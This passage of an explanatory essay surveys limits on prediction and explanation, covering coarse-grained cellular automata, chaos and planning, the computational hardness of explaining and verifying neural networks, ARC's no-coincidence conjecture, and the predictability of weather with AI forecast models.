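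*Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) makes the stronger claim that a dynamical system chosen at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1, meaning that no rule shorter than the system's output can generate it. This definition concerns compression, not speed. Rule 30's whole history follows from a one-line rule and a single black cell, so it compresses extremely well, however long it takes to compute. There is also no reason to think that nature's laws are a random draw from all possible ones.

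### Predicting an irreducible system at a larger scale

Irreducibility is about a system's exact state, which scientists seldom need to know. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether cellular automata are easier to predict at the level of groups of cells.

They divided the row into groups of N cells and chose a projection, which turns each group into one coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule, B, that would predict the coarse cells of the original rule, A. For every possible starting row x, it had to satisfy:

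P(A run for N steps from x) = B run for one step from P(x)

Here P is the projection, which blurs a state of the detailed system into a state of the simpler one. Running the detailed system and then applying P must give exactly the same result as applying P to the starting state and then running the simpler system.

To test a projection, they ran A for N steps on every possible pattern of three neighbouring groups and noted the resulting coarse colour of the middle group. If that colour depended only on the three coarse colours at the start, the results formed the table for B. If two patterns with the same starting coarse colours gave different results, they rejected the projection and tried another.

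Rule 146 looks random in detail. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is the only black cell of the three. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier.

We can check this by working backwards. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A group is therefore all black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring groups were all black at the start. The same kind of projection fails for groups of two, because two adjacent black cells can also come from the pattern black, white, white, black.

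This makes solid black regions easy to predict. A block of 30 black cells, or ten coarse cells, loses one cell from each end at every step and disappears after 15 steps, whatever surrounds it. Changing a few cells elsewhere may alter the detailed pattern over a growing area, but the coarse prediction stays the same as long as every group keeps its coarse colour.

However, the coarse picture may not contain much information. If each cell starts black or white with equal probability, one group in 8 is solid black at the start, and one in 512 after a single coarse step. From then on, rule 128 mostly predicts that no group will be solid black, and it gives no information about the complicated pattern that remains.

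### The rules that resisted

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. None of the simple elementary rules turned into a complicated one. Their examples, which include a larger automaton built by Albert and Culik, differ greatly in how much they leave to predict.

| Original rule | Group size | Coarse rule | What remains predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
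| 146 | 3 | Rule 128 | The shrinking of solid black regions |
| 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic | 2 | A three-colour rule | Where the road is empty, flowing or jammed |
| 110 | 5 | Rule 0, which turns every cell white | That one five-cell pattern never appears after the start |
| Albert and Culik's 14-colour automaton | 2 | A four-colour rule that copies each cell | Three kinds of lasting structure |

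The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes many rules that were already simple. Rule 110, which matters most to the argument, reduced to a trivial rule. Rule 110 cannot produce the pattern white, black, white, black, white, so one can correctly predict that this pattern will be absent at all later times. The other reductions of rule 110 kept most of the detail. With groups of 12 cells, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns. Albert and Culik's automaton, which can also carry out any computation, is a better example. But Albert and Culik had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it with entries that made many cells keep their colour.

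Every attempt to coarse-grain the other 16 rules failed. These are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions made by swapping left with right or black with white. Rule 154 belongs to one of Wolfram's simpler classes, so coarse-graining attempts can fail even on a rule that doesn't look complicated.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had merely run out of computing power. With groups of four cells, the table for three neighbouring groups takes 16,384 bits to write out, but the original eight-bit rule is enough to generate it. They conjectured that tables with so much hidden structure nearly always allow some coarse-graining once the groups are large enough. They then tested thousands of random automata. As the groups grew, the share with at least one missing pattern, and hence a reduction to rule 0, approached 100%.

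That experiment is weak evidence about rule 30. In each of the 16 rules, including rule 30, changing one of the two outer cells always changes the result, so any pattern has a predecessor that can be built cell by cell. Because no pattern is missing, a reduction to rule 0 is impossible at any group size. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found projections for many random automata when they required each coarse colour to cover half the patterns. This is more encouraging, but it doesn't show that rule 30 has such a projection.

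Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, checked every pair of elementary rules with groups of up to seven cells, whereas the earlier complete search had stopped at four. They could search further because their program abandoned a projection as soon as part of it broke the matching condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with groups of five or six cells, but still found none for the same 16 rules. The search covered only coarse rules with two colours, and no finite search can rule out coarse-grainings with larger groups. Song and Grochow left open how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at all.

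These experiments disprove the claim that an irreducible system must be unpredictable at every scale, although they do not show that the coarse description is enough to answer the questions people care about.

### Why large-scale order can survive

In physics, large-scale descriptions are often much more useful than these. One reason is universality, meaning that systems made of very different parts can behave in the same way at large scales. (The word has a separate meaning in computing, where a universal machine is one that can run any program.) When a liquid and its vapour are heated together under pressure, their densities become more alike, until at a critical temperature T_c the difference disappears. Close to that point, the difference is proportional to:

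(T_c − T)^β

The exponent β is about 0.33 for many fluids. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent as they approach their critical temperatures, although magnets and fluids have almost nothing in common at the atomic scale.

Physicists explain this by coarse-graining repeatedly, a method called renormalisation. They group neighbouring parts, work out how the groups interact, then group the groups. At each stage, most of the microscopic differences between materials matter less, until different materials obey the same large-scale rule. The cellular automata include a small example, in which rule 105 becomes rule 150 when its cells are grouped in pairs, and rule 150 can be coarse-grained into itself.

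The exponent shared under universality holds only near the critical point, and it doesn't give the critical temperature, which researchers must measure or calculate for each material. Universality also depends on a great many similar parts interacting in similar ways, which describes a fluid reasonably well but often not an economy.

In the 2005 paper *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?* and the book *Bigger than Chaos*, the philosopher Michael Strevens offers an explanation of how less uniform systems, such as ecosystems, can have stable long-run frequencies even when single outcomes are unpredictable. Consider a wheel with alternating red and black sectors. A tiny change in the speed of a spin changes the colour on which the wheel stops, so nobody can predict a single spin. This sensitivity also means that about half the speeds within any narrow range lead to red, so red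 will come up about half the time unless the person spinning the wheel can control the speed very finely.

Strevens argues that something similar can happen with animals. Whether foxes catch a particular rabbit this month depends on many details of where each animal wanders, but those details tend to average out, leaving a probability that depends on large-scale facts such as the number of foxes. If that probability is 5% and the rabbits' fates are independent, foxes will catch about 50 rabbits in a population of 1,000, typically give or take 7. In a population of a million, they will catch about 50,000, give or take 220, an error of less than half a percent.

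Strevens's account explains why a science of complex systems is possible when their parts behave nearly independently, but researchers still have to check whether a given system meets that condition, on which the argument depends heavily. Depositors in a bank may not meet it, because they watch one another. If each withdrawal makes the next more likely, a large number of depositors no longer guarantees predictable total withdrawals.

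### Chaos as a limit on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes their worked example, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. The aim is to keep the ball between the disks as long as possible.

If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it meets a disk of radius R at a point where the surface is tilted differently by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, the error is at least:

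2L × d/R

With disks of radius 2 centimetres set 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than that. Aiming to within a tenth of a millimetre makes about three bounces predictable, and aiming a million times more precisely adds only about nine more.

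This is a convincing limit on predicting the ball's path, and it holds however intelligent the player is. But Heninger mistakenly infers from it that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently. He concedes that professional players do well by catching the ball with the flippers and keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A reviewer in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference, because controlling a system is a different problem from predicting it.

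Feedback can keep errors from compounding. A player who could measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce would face an error of about half a millimetre each time, instead of one that grew fivefold with each bounce. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which rapid vibration can hold upright. But one reply to Heninger and Johnson points out that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wants soon after the controller loses contact with it.

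*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made planning useless, humans could not plan either. Chaos theory does not support the possible reply that humans have already found most of the world's predictable structure, leaving little for a greater intelligence to find. Heninger and Johnson themselves accept that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance.

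They are more tentative about people, but think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that although single neurons can behave chaotically, it is not known whether this affects behaviour as a whole. A manipulator might also need to know only which message usually works, and chaos in an individual brain would not necessarily prevent that.

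### General methods and particular questions

An undecidability proof rules out any method that works in every case, but particular cases may still be solvable. Moore illustrated the halting problem with a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would halt, but Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, established that it never will. Similarly, Quanta Magazine explains that physicists may be able to calculate the energy gap of copper, although no method works for all materials. Fluids can be built to have undecidable paths, but in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that the solution took 88 hours.

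The halting problem does not arise for a neural network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps. If its inputs also have a limited size, someone could in principle answer any question about its outputs by trying every input. The obstacle is the number of inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹²⁰.

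## Proofs that neural networks are hard to explain in the worst case

Trying every input to a network takes far too long, even for small images. Computer scientists have proved that, for several natural questions about networks, no cleverer method is quick on every network either, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP.

A method is quick if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution, such as a completed school timetable, is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that NP-complete problems have no quick method.

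### Explaining a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied models that turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. They considered three questions about the answer in one particular case:

- Minimum change: how few inputs would have to change to reverse the answer?
- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that, held at their present values, guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are?
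- Counting completions: with some inputs held fixed, how many settings of the others lead to a yes?

Suppose a lender gives applicants 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 1 for owning a car, subtracts 2 for an existing debt, and lends to anyone with at least 5 points. This rule is a single-layer network with four inputs. An applicant with a job, savings, a car and no debt scores 9. Losing the job would reverse the decision, so the minimum change is one input. The job and the savings together are a sufficient reason, because the worst setting of the other two inputs still leaves 6 points. No single input is sufficient. If only the job is fixed, 6 of the 8 settings of the other inputs lead to a loan.

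One can answer the first two questions for a single-layer network of any size by ranking the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision and working down from the top. No comparably simple method works for a multilayer network.

| Question | Decision tree | Single-layer network | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
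| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem is quick to check, in this case with a single counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly, and that #P, the counting version of NP, is harder still.

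Multilayer networks are hard to explain in the worst case because they can compute any logical formula. Many networks use neurons that output max(0, s), where s is the weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) swaps 0 and 1. Copies of these two neurons can be combined to compute any given formula. Deciding whether any input makes the resulting network output 1 is then the same as deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which was the first problem proved NP-complete. The proofs therefore rely on networks built to encode a logic problem, and they don't establish that a network trained on photographs encodes one.

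Barceló and colleagues found that all these hardness results hold even for networks with only a few layers. They needed a finer classification and an extra unproved assumption to separate shallow networks from deep ones. Under that assumption, the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and that the ranking of models depends on the question. For example, a decision tree is harder to explain than a single-layer network on one question and easier on another.

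Very simple models can also be hard to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that these questions are intractable for just two linear models voting together, but tractable for a small, fixed number of decision trees. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) showed in *Additive Models Explained* that, for models that apply a separate function to each input and add up the results, the minimum change is quick to find if each input has only a few possible values. The problem becomes NP-complete if the inputs vary continuously and each function is a neural network. Two linear models are not a complex system, so this kind of hardness is a poor measure of complexity in the sense used for ecosystems or the atmosphere.

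### Verifying networks and finding circuits

Verification means proving that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. For example, an engineer may want to show that no slight change to a picture of a stop sign makes a network read it as a speed limit sign. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for networks of max(0, s) neurons. Once it is settled which neurons are on and which are off (output 0), the network is linear and easy to analyse, but k neurons have up to 2ᵏ such combinations.

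In the same paper, Katz and colleagues verified safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such neurons each. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of neuron states would have been impossible, so their program considered both states of a neuron only when necessary. Many later verifiers save time by calculating outer bounds on the output instead of its exact range. If the bounds exclude the forbidden output, the network is safe. If they don't, the network may still be safe, and the verifier must do more computation or stop without an answer.

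To understand how a network works, researchers often look for a circuit, a small subset of its parts that reproduces some behaviour on its own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer networks, and that several kinds of approximation do not make them tractable. One of the easier versions they found is the search for a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one part it cannot do without. A binary search finds one in about 10 tests for a network of 1,000 parts, but most of the circuit's parts may be unnecessary.

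*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes stricter standards and illustrates them with a toy network of six parts. One part alone computes the right output, and the others cancel out. The example shows that removing parts one at a time can fail to reveal superfluous ones. A three-part circuit in this network fails if it loses any single part, but works perfectly if it loses two particular parts together, which leaves only the part that computes the right output.

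Hadad and colleagues also measured how much harder it is to prove that a circuit behaves like the full network than to test it on samples. They took small image-recognition networks and removed parts one at a time for as long as the remaining circuit's output stayed close to the full network's. One version of the method tested this on sample images. The other used a verifier to prove it for every image within a small distance of the samples.

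| Images | Time with samples | Share of sampled circuits that held for all nearby images | Time with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held, by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones (about 19 parts compared with 16 for everyday objects). But verification took about 13,000 times as long for everyday objects. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. But they report that existing software can often efficiently solve the NP-complete step in their search for the smallest circuits.

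### Hard problems that people solve anyway

Training a neural network is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights let a network of three neurons, two feeding into a third, classify a given set of examples correctly. The neurons in their proof only switch on or off, but the number of inputs can be arbitrarily large.

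Yet engineers train networks with billions of weights every day. They avoid Blum and Rivest's problem because they can use larger networks, accept an imperfect fit, and train on real-world data rather than data designed to make training difficult. Blum and Rivest gave an example of a hard training problem that becomes easier with a more powerful network. Training still fails on some tasks that are easy to state. For example, ordinary gradient descent learns practically nothing when the inputs are long strings of random bits and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of ones.

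Protein folding is a similar case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of water-repelling and water-attracting beads on a cubic grid, and the best fold puts the most water-repelling beads next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-complete. Yet in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbones of real proteins with a median error of about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

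AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins, which are a special selection because a cell can't use a chain that takes billions of years to find its best shape. Its success therefore doesn't refute the proof or provide a quick method for the bead model. AlphaFold was also trained on well over 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured, and it compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. Jumper and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2021 that its accuracy falls sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. Across all human proteins, it predicted the positions of only 58% of the amino acids with confidence, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. It also does poorly on proteins that switch between two shapes. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested it on 98 of these and found that 94% of its predictions matched one shape and missed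 the other.

These cases show that an NP-hardness proof is weak evidence about how hard the instances people meet in practice are. Trained networks may well be easier to explain than the networks in the proofs, although no theorem establishes this. The comparison with proteins is limited, because biologists can check a prediction by measuring the protein's shape, and AlphaFold had a large collection of known shapes to learn from. Nobody has a similar collection of correct explanations for large networks, and even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

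Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved in *Hard to Explain* that explanations can be harder to find when they only have to hold for realistic inputs. Their example is a decision tree that sorts images of the digits 0 and 1. Finding a sufficient reason from which no pixel can be dropped is quick if the reason has to hold for every possible image, including pictures of cats. If it has to hold only for realistic zeros and ones, a neural network may be needed to determine which images are realistic. The explanation then depends on the behaviour of both models, and finding it becomes NP-hard.

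### What a weaker guarantee costs

Even approximate explanations can be hard to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proved that, if P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee finding a sufficient reason for a single neural network decision that is within a fixed factor of the smallest, such as at most twice its size. Barceló and colleagues showed that a quick method can count completions for single-layer networks to within any chosen percentage of the true count, but that under standard assumptions no such method exists for multilayer networks.

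Another option is a probabilistic guarantee, which holds for most inputs instead of all of them. Checking one takes little computation, because 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate how often a network gives a certain answer to within about one percentage point, however complicated the network is. This doesn't contradict the result about counting, which concerns error relative to the true number. If one input in a billion leads to a yes, 10,000 samples will almost certainly include no such input, and an estimate of zero is within one percentage point but misses every case. If none of the 10,000 samples fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, so a service that answers a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

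Finding a small set of inputs that meets a probabilistic guarantee is NP-hard even for decision trees. One difficulty is that fixing another input can make the answer less certain. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job or no debt, and that half of all applicants have a job and half have a debt, independently. A random applicant has a 75% chance of approval. For an approved applicant with both a job and a debt, fixing only the debt lowers that chance to 50%. A method that adds or drops inputs one at a time can therefore miss a smaller set that meets the guarantee.

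This difficulty disappears if the guarantee only has to hold on average. If we pick two applicants at random, the lender treats them alike 62.5% of the time, and if we pick two with the same debt status, the figure rises to 75%. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that fixing more inputs never lowers this average. So for any model that runs quickly and a fixed set of data, we can quickly find a set of inputs that meets the guarantee on average but would fail it if any input were dropped. This set shows which inputs generally matter to the lender, but a rejected applicant probably wants to know which ones mattered in their own case.

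### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP rules out quick methods but does not show how slow the best method must be. To show that, researchers have often relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true. It states that, for some constant ε > 0, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps.

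In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post of 28 October on their blog, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced a proof that ETH is false. Anthropic published a refutation too. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take a number of steps that grows as:

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH, but it falls very slowly. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, it is still about 97% of n for a million variables, and it does not reach a tenth of n until there are roughly 2^20,000 variables. Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates when an improved version of the algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods. In the most favourable case, with as many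 clauses as variables, this takes about 2^420 clauses, or 10^126, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. In an interview with The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

The refutation affects claims about networks that assumed ETH. For example, Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier used ETH to argue that known brute-force methods for training two-layer networks are essentially the best possible as the number of inputs grows. That argument no longer works, although their conclusion could still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds derived from ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older assumption called the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is unproved but which the new algorithms do not contradict.

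The results of Barceló and colleagues, Blum and Rivest, and Katz and colleagues do not depend on ETH. Their proofs of NP-completeness need no unproven assumption. Only the further conclusion that no quick method exists relies on P ≠ NP, which is still open. Barceló and colleagues derived the hardness of the minimum-change question from vertex cover, a graph problem. Vertex cover remains NP-complete even though it is among the problems for which the refutation gives a subexponential algorithm, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains.

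### The no-coincidence conjecture

Most of these results concern how long it takes to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit AI safety group, has a conjecture about whether a checkable explanation exists at all. ARC published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, building on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

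The formal version is about reversible logic circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits in such a way that the output always determines the input. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which receives a circuit C and a piece of advice π no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size, such that:

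- for every circuit C with property P, some advice π makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have property P. If n is 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. Each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so a typical random circuit has about 1,024 such inputs. The probability of having none is roughly e^(−1,024), or less than 1 in 10^400. A circuit with property P must therefore have some unusual structure, and the conjecture is that a short piece of advice can always point to it.

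V may accept some circuits that lack property P, provided that it rejects nearly all random circuits, so the advice doesn't have to prove that C has P. This makes the conjecture easier to believe, because a proof that no input has a certain feature may have to be extremely long. A circuit deliberately scrambled to hide its structure is not an obvious counterexample, since the advice could describe how to unscramble it.

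ARC is interested in this because some failures are too rare for sampling to catch. If a network never does something harmful that a random network would do, the reason might help estimate how likely the harm is on new inputs. Even if the conjecture is true, people might not be able to understand the advice, and finding it could take as long as trying every input. The conjecture also compares logic circuits with random ones, so extending it to trained networks would take further work.

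ARC had neither a proof nor a counterexample when it published the conjecture. An outright refutation would be a major result because it would prove that P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, V could test for property P directly, without any advice, and the conjecture would be true.

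## The forecasting record for weather

We need a record of forecasts and outcomes to judge how well people can predict a particular system in practice, because worst-case proofs do not settle that question. Few complex systems have a better record of this kind than the atmosphere. Weather services have run computer forecasts every day for decades and compared them with what happened.

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimates that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. They caught up around 2000, when forecasters learned to make better use of satellite data.

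Nearly all of this progress came from physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step through time. AI weather models are neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather. They take in the state of the atmosphere at one time and predict its state some hours later, then use that prediction as input to forecast further ahead. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) compared a Google DeepMind model with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts used to show the range of possible outcomes. For general weather five days ahead, the AI model had a lead of 27 hours, or roughly a decade of progress at the historical rate.

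### Lorenz's finite limit

In a simple chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the forecast horizon, so there is no limit to how far ahead one can forecast. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may have such a limit, because it contains motion on many scales and the smallest motions change fastest. A cumulus cloud can form and vanish within an hour, while a large storm system lasts for days.

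If instruments miss only motions smaller than a kilometre, those motions soon make motions twice their size unpredictable. The errors then spread to motions twice as large again, and so on up to whole weather systems. Better instruments add stages only at the start of this sequence, where the stages are shortest.

In one standard description of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each stage then lasts about 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. If the last stage takes five days (a figure chosen for illustration), the total is:

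5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

The three largest stages account for about 10 days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only 3.4 more days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to small changes. With the values Lorenz chose, cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks.

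The argument depends on how much energy the small motions have. Lorenz himself stated that if energy falls steeply enough as motions get smaller, every stage takes about the same time and the total time has no limit. Aircraft measurements show a steep fall at scales of around a thousand kilometres and a gentler one below a few hundred, so the mathematics alone does not determine the limit for real weather.

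Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early global model in which errors doubled every five days. They also cite criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model omits friction and the process by which storms draw energy from temperature differences. Simulations that include these give somewhat longer limits. In detailed simulations, the difference between two nearly identical runs stops growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These estimates depend on how accurately the models simulate the growth of small errors.

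### Choosing the start in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They took starting states of the atmosphere from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They ran GraphCast forward, compared its forecast with ERA5 data for the following days, and changed the starting state slightly to reduce the difference. They found each change with the gradient calculation used in training, but kept the network's weights fixed. After many repetitions with a two-day forecast, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued.

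They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The adjustments cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases, which they optimised over 32 days, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days. The adjustments were plausible in size, about as large as the typical error in an estimate of the atmosphere's state.

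But the procedure used the weather of the following weeks to choose the start, so this is not a 30-day forecast. A simple chaotic rule shows how little such a fit can mean. The rule starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. If each number in the sequence, including the first, counts as heads when it is at least a half and tails otherwise, the results are the binary digits of the starting number. So for any 30 coin tosses, some starting number reproduces them exactly, but nobody could have used it to predict the tosses, because choosing it requires knowing how they landed.

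The GraphCast fit is more demanding than this. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, although this ratio overstates the difficulty because weather at neighbouring places and times is similar. Longer fits also needed ever finer adjustments, so Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days when they used arithmetic with about seven significant digits, which is already more precise than any weather station's temperature measurements. They went further only with double precision.

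The same approach can produce weather that never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to a model's starting state for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The model then produced a storm that turned west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Therefore, a starting state that leads a model to a particular outcome is not necessarily the state the atmosphere was in.

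If the adjusted starting conditions were closer to the true state of the atmosphere, they should also improve other models' forecasts. Vonich and Hakim tested them in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. The smaller improvement suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own errors. However, Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information, so its result may understate how much the adjustments corrected the starting conditions.

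A November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, supports this reading. For 36 dates in 2017, Vonich and Hakim compared adjusting the forecast's initial conditions with adjusting GraphCast's weights, in each case to fit the following ten days.

| What they adjusted | Adjustable numbers | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|---|
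| The start | 10.8 million | 79% |
| The model, with one correction for all ten days | 0.18 million | 76% |
| Both | 11 million | 80% |
| The model, with a new correction each day | 1.8 million | 87% |

Changing the model worked almost as well as changing the starting conditions, so we can't tell from a good fit which of the two was wrong. In another test, changes to the starting conditions were accepted only if they improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. Without this rule, the changes cut GraphCast's error in a standard pressure-related measure by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, the reductions were 31% and 21%. Improvement in both models is better evidence that the changes corrected real errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere, although both models learned from ERA5 and may share its errors.

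Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the success of daily corrections makes their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result less certain, because they cannot tell where meaningful fitting becomes overfitting. Even the rule about Pangu-Weather relied on knowing the later weather. A real 30-day forecast would require finding the right initial conditions on the day the forecast starts, and nobody has shown how to do that.

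### Accurate models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast also lacks the rapid growth of small-scale errors that Lorenz's limit depends on. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues investigated why AI weather models lack this growth and whether its absence helps explain their accuracy.

Researchers started weather models from slightly different states and made the differences smaller and smaller. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grew fastest, by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further extended the forecast very little. In the AI models, differences of every size grew at about the same exponential rate. The AI models are still chaotic, but they behave like simple systems in which each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

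Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run backwards, taking today's weather and producing yesterday's. Their backward network had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the equivalent forward network. A backward forecast would be expected to fail quickly, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, as when a drop of ink spreads through water, and reversing the equations makes tiny errors grow rapidly.

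They traced both oddities to coarse-graining. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, and most models step forward by 6 to 24 hours at a time. To test this, they used a standard set of equations that Lorenz devised in 1996, with 8 slow variables that represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different amounts of detail.

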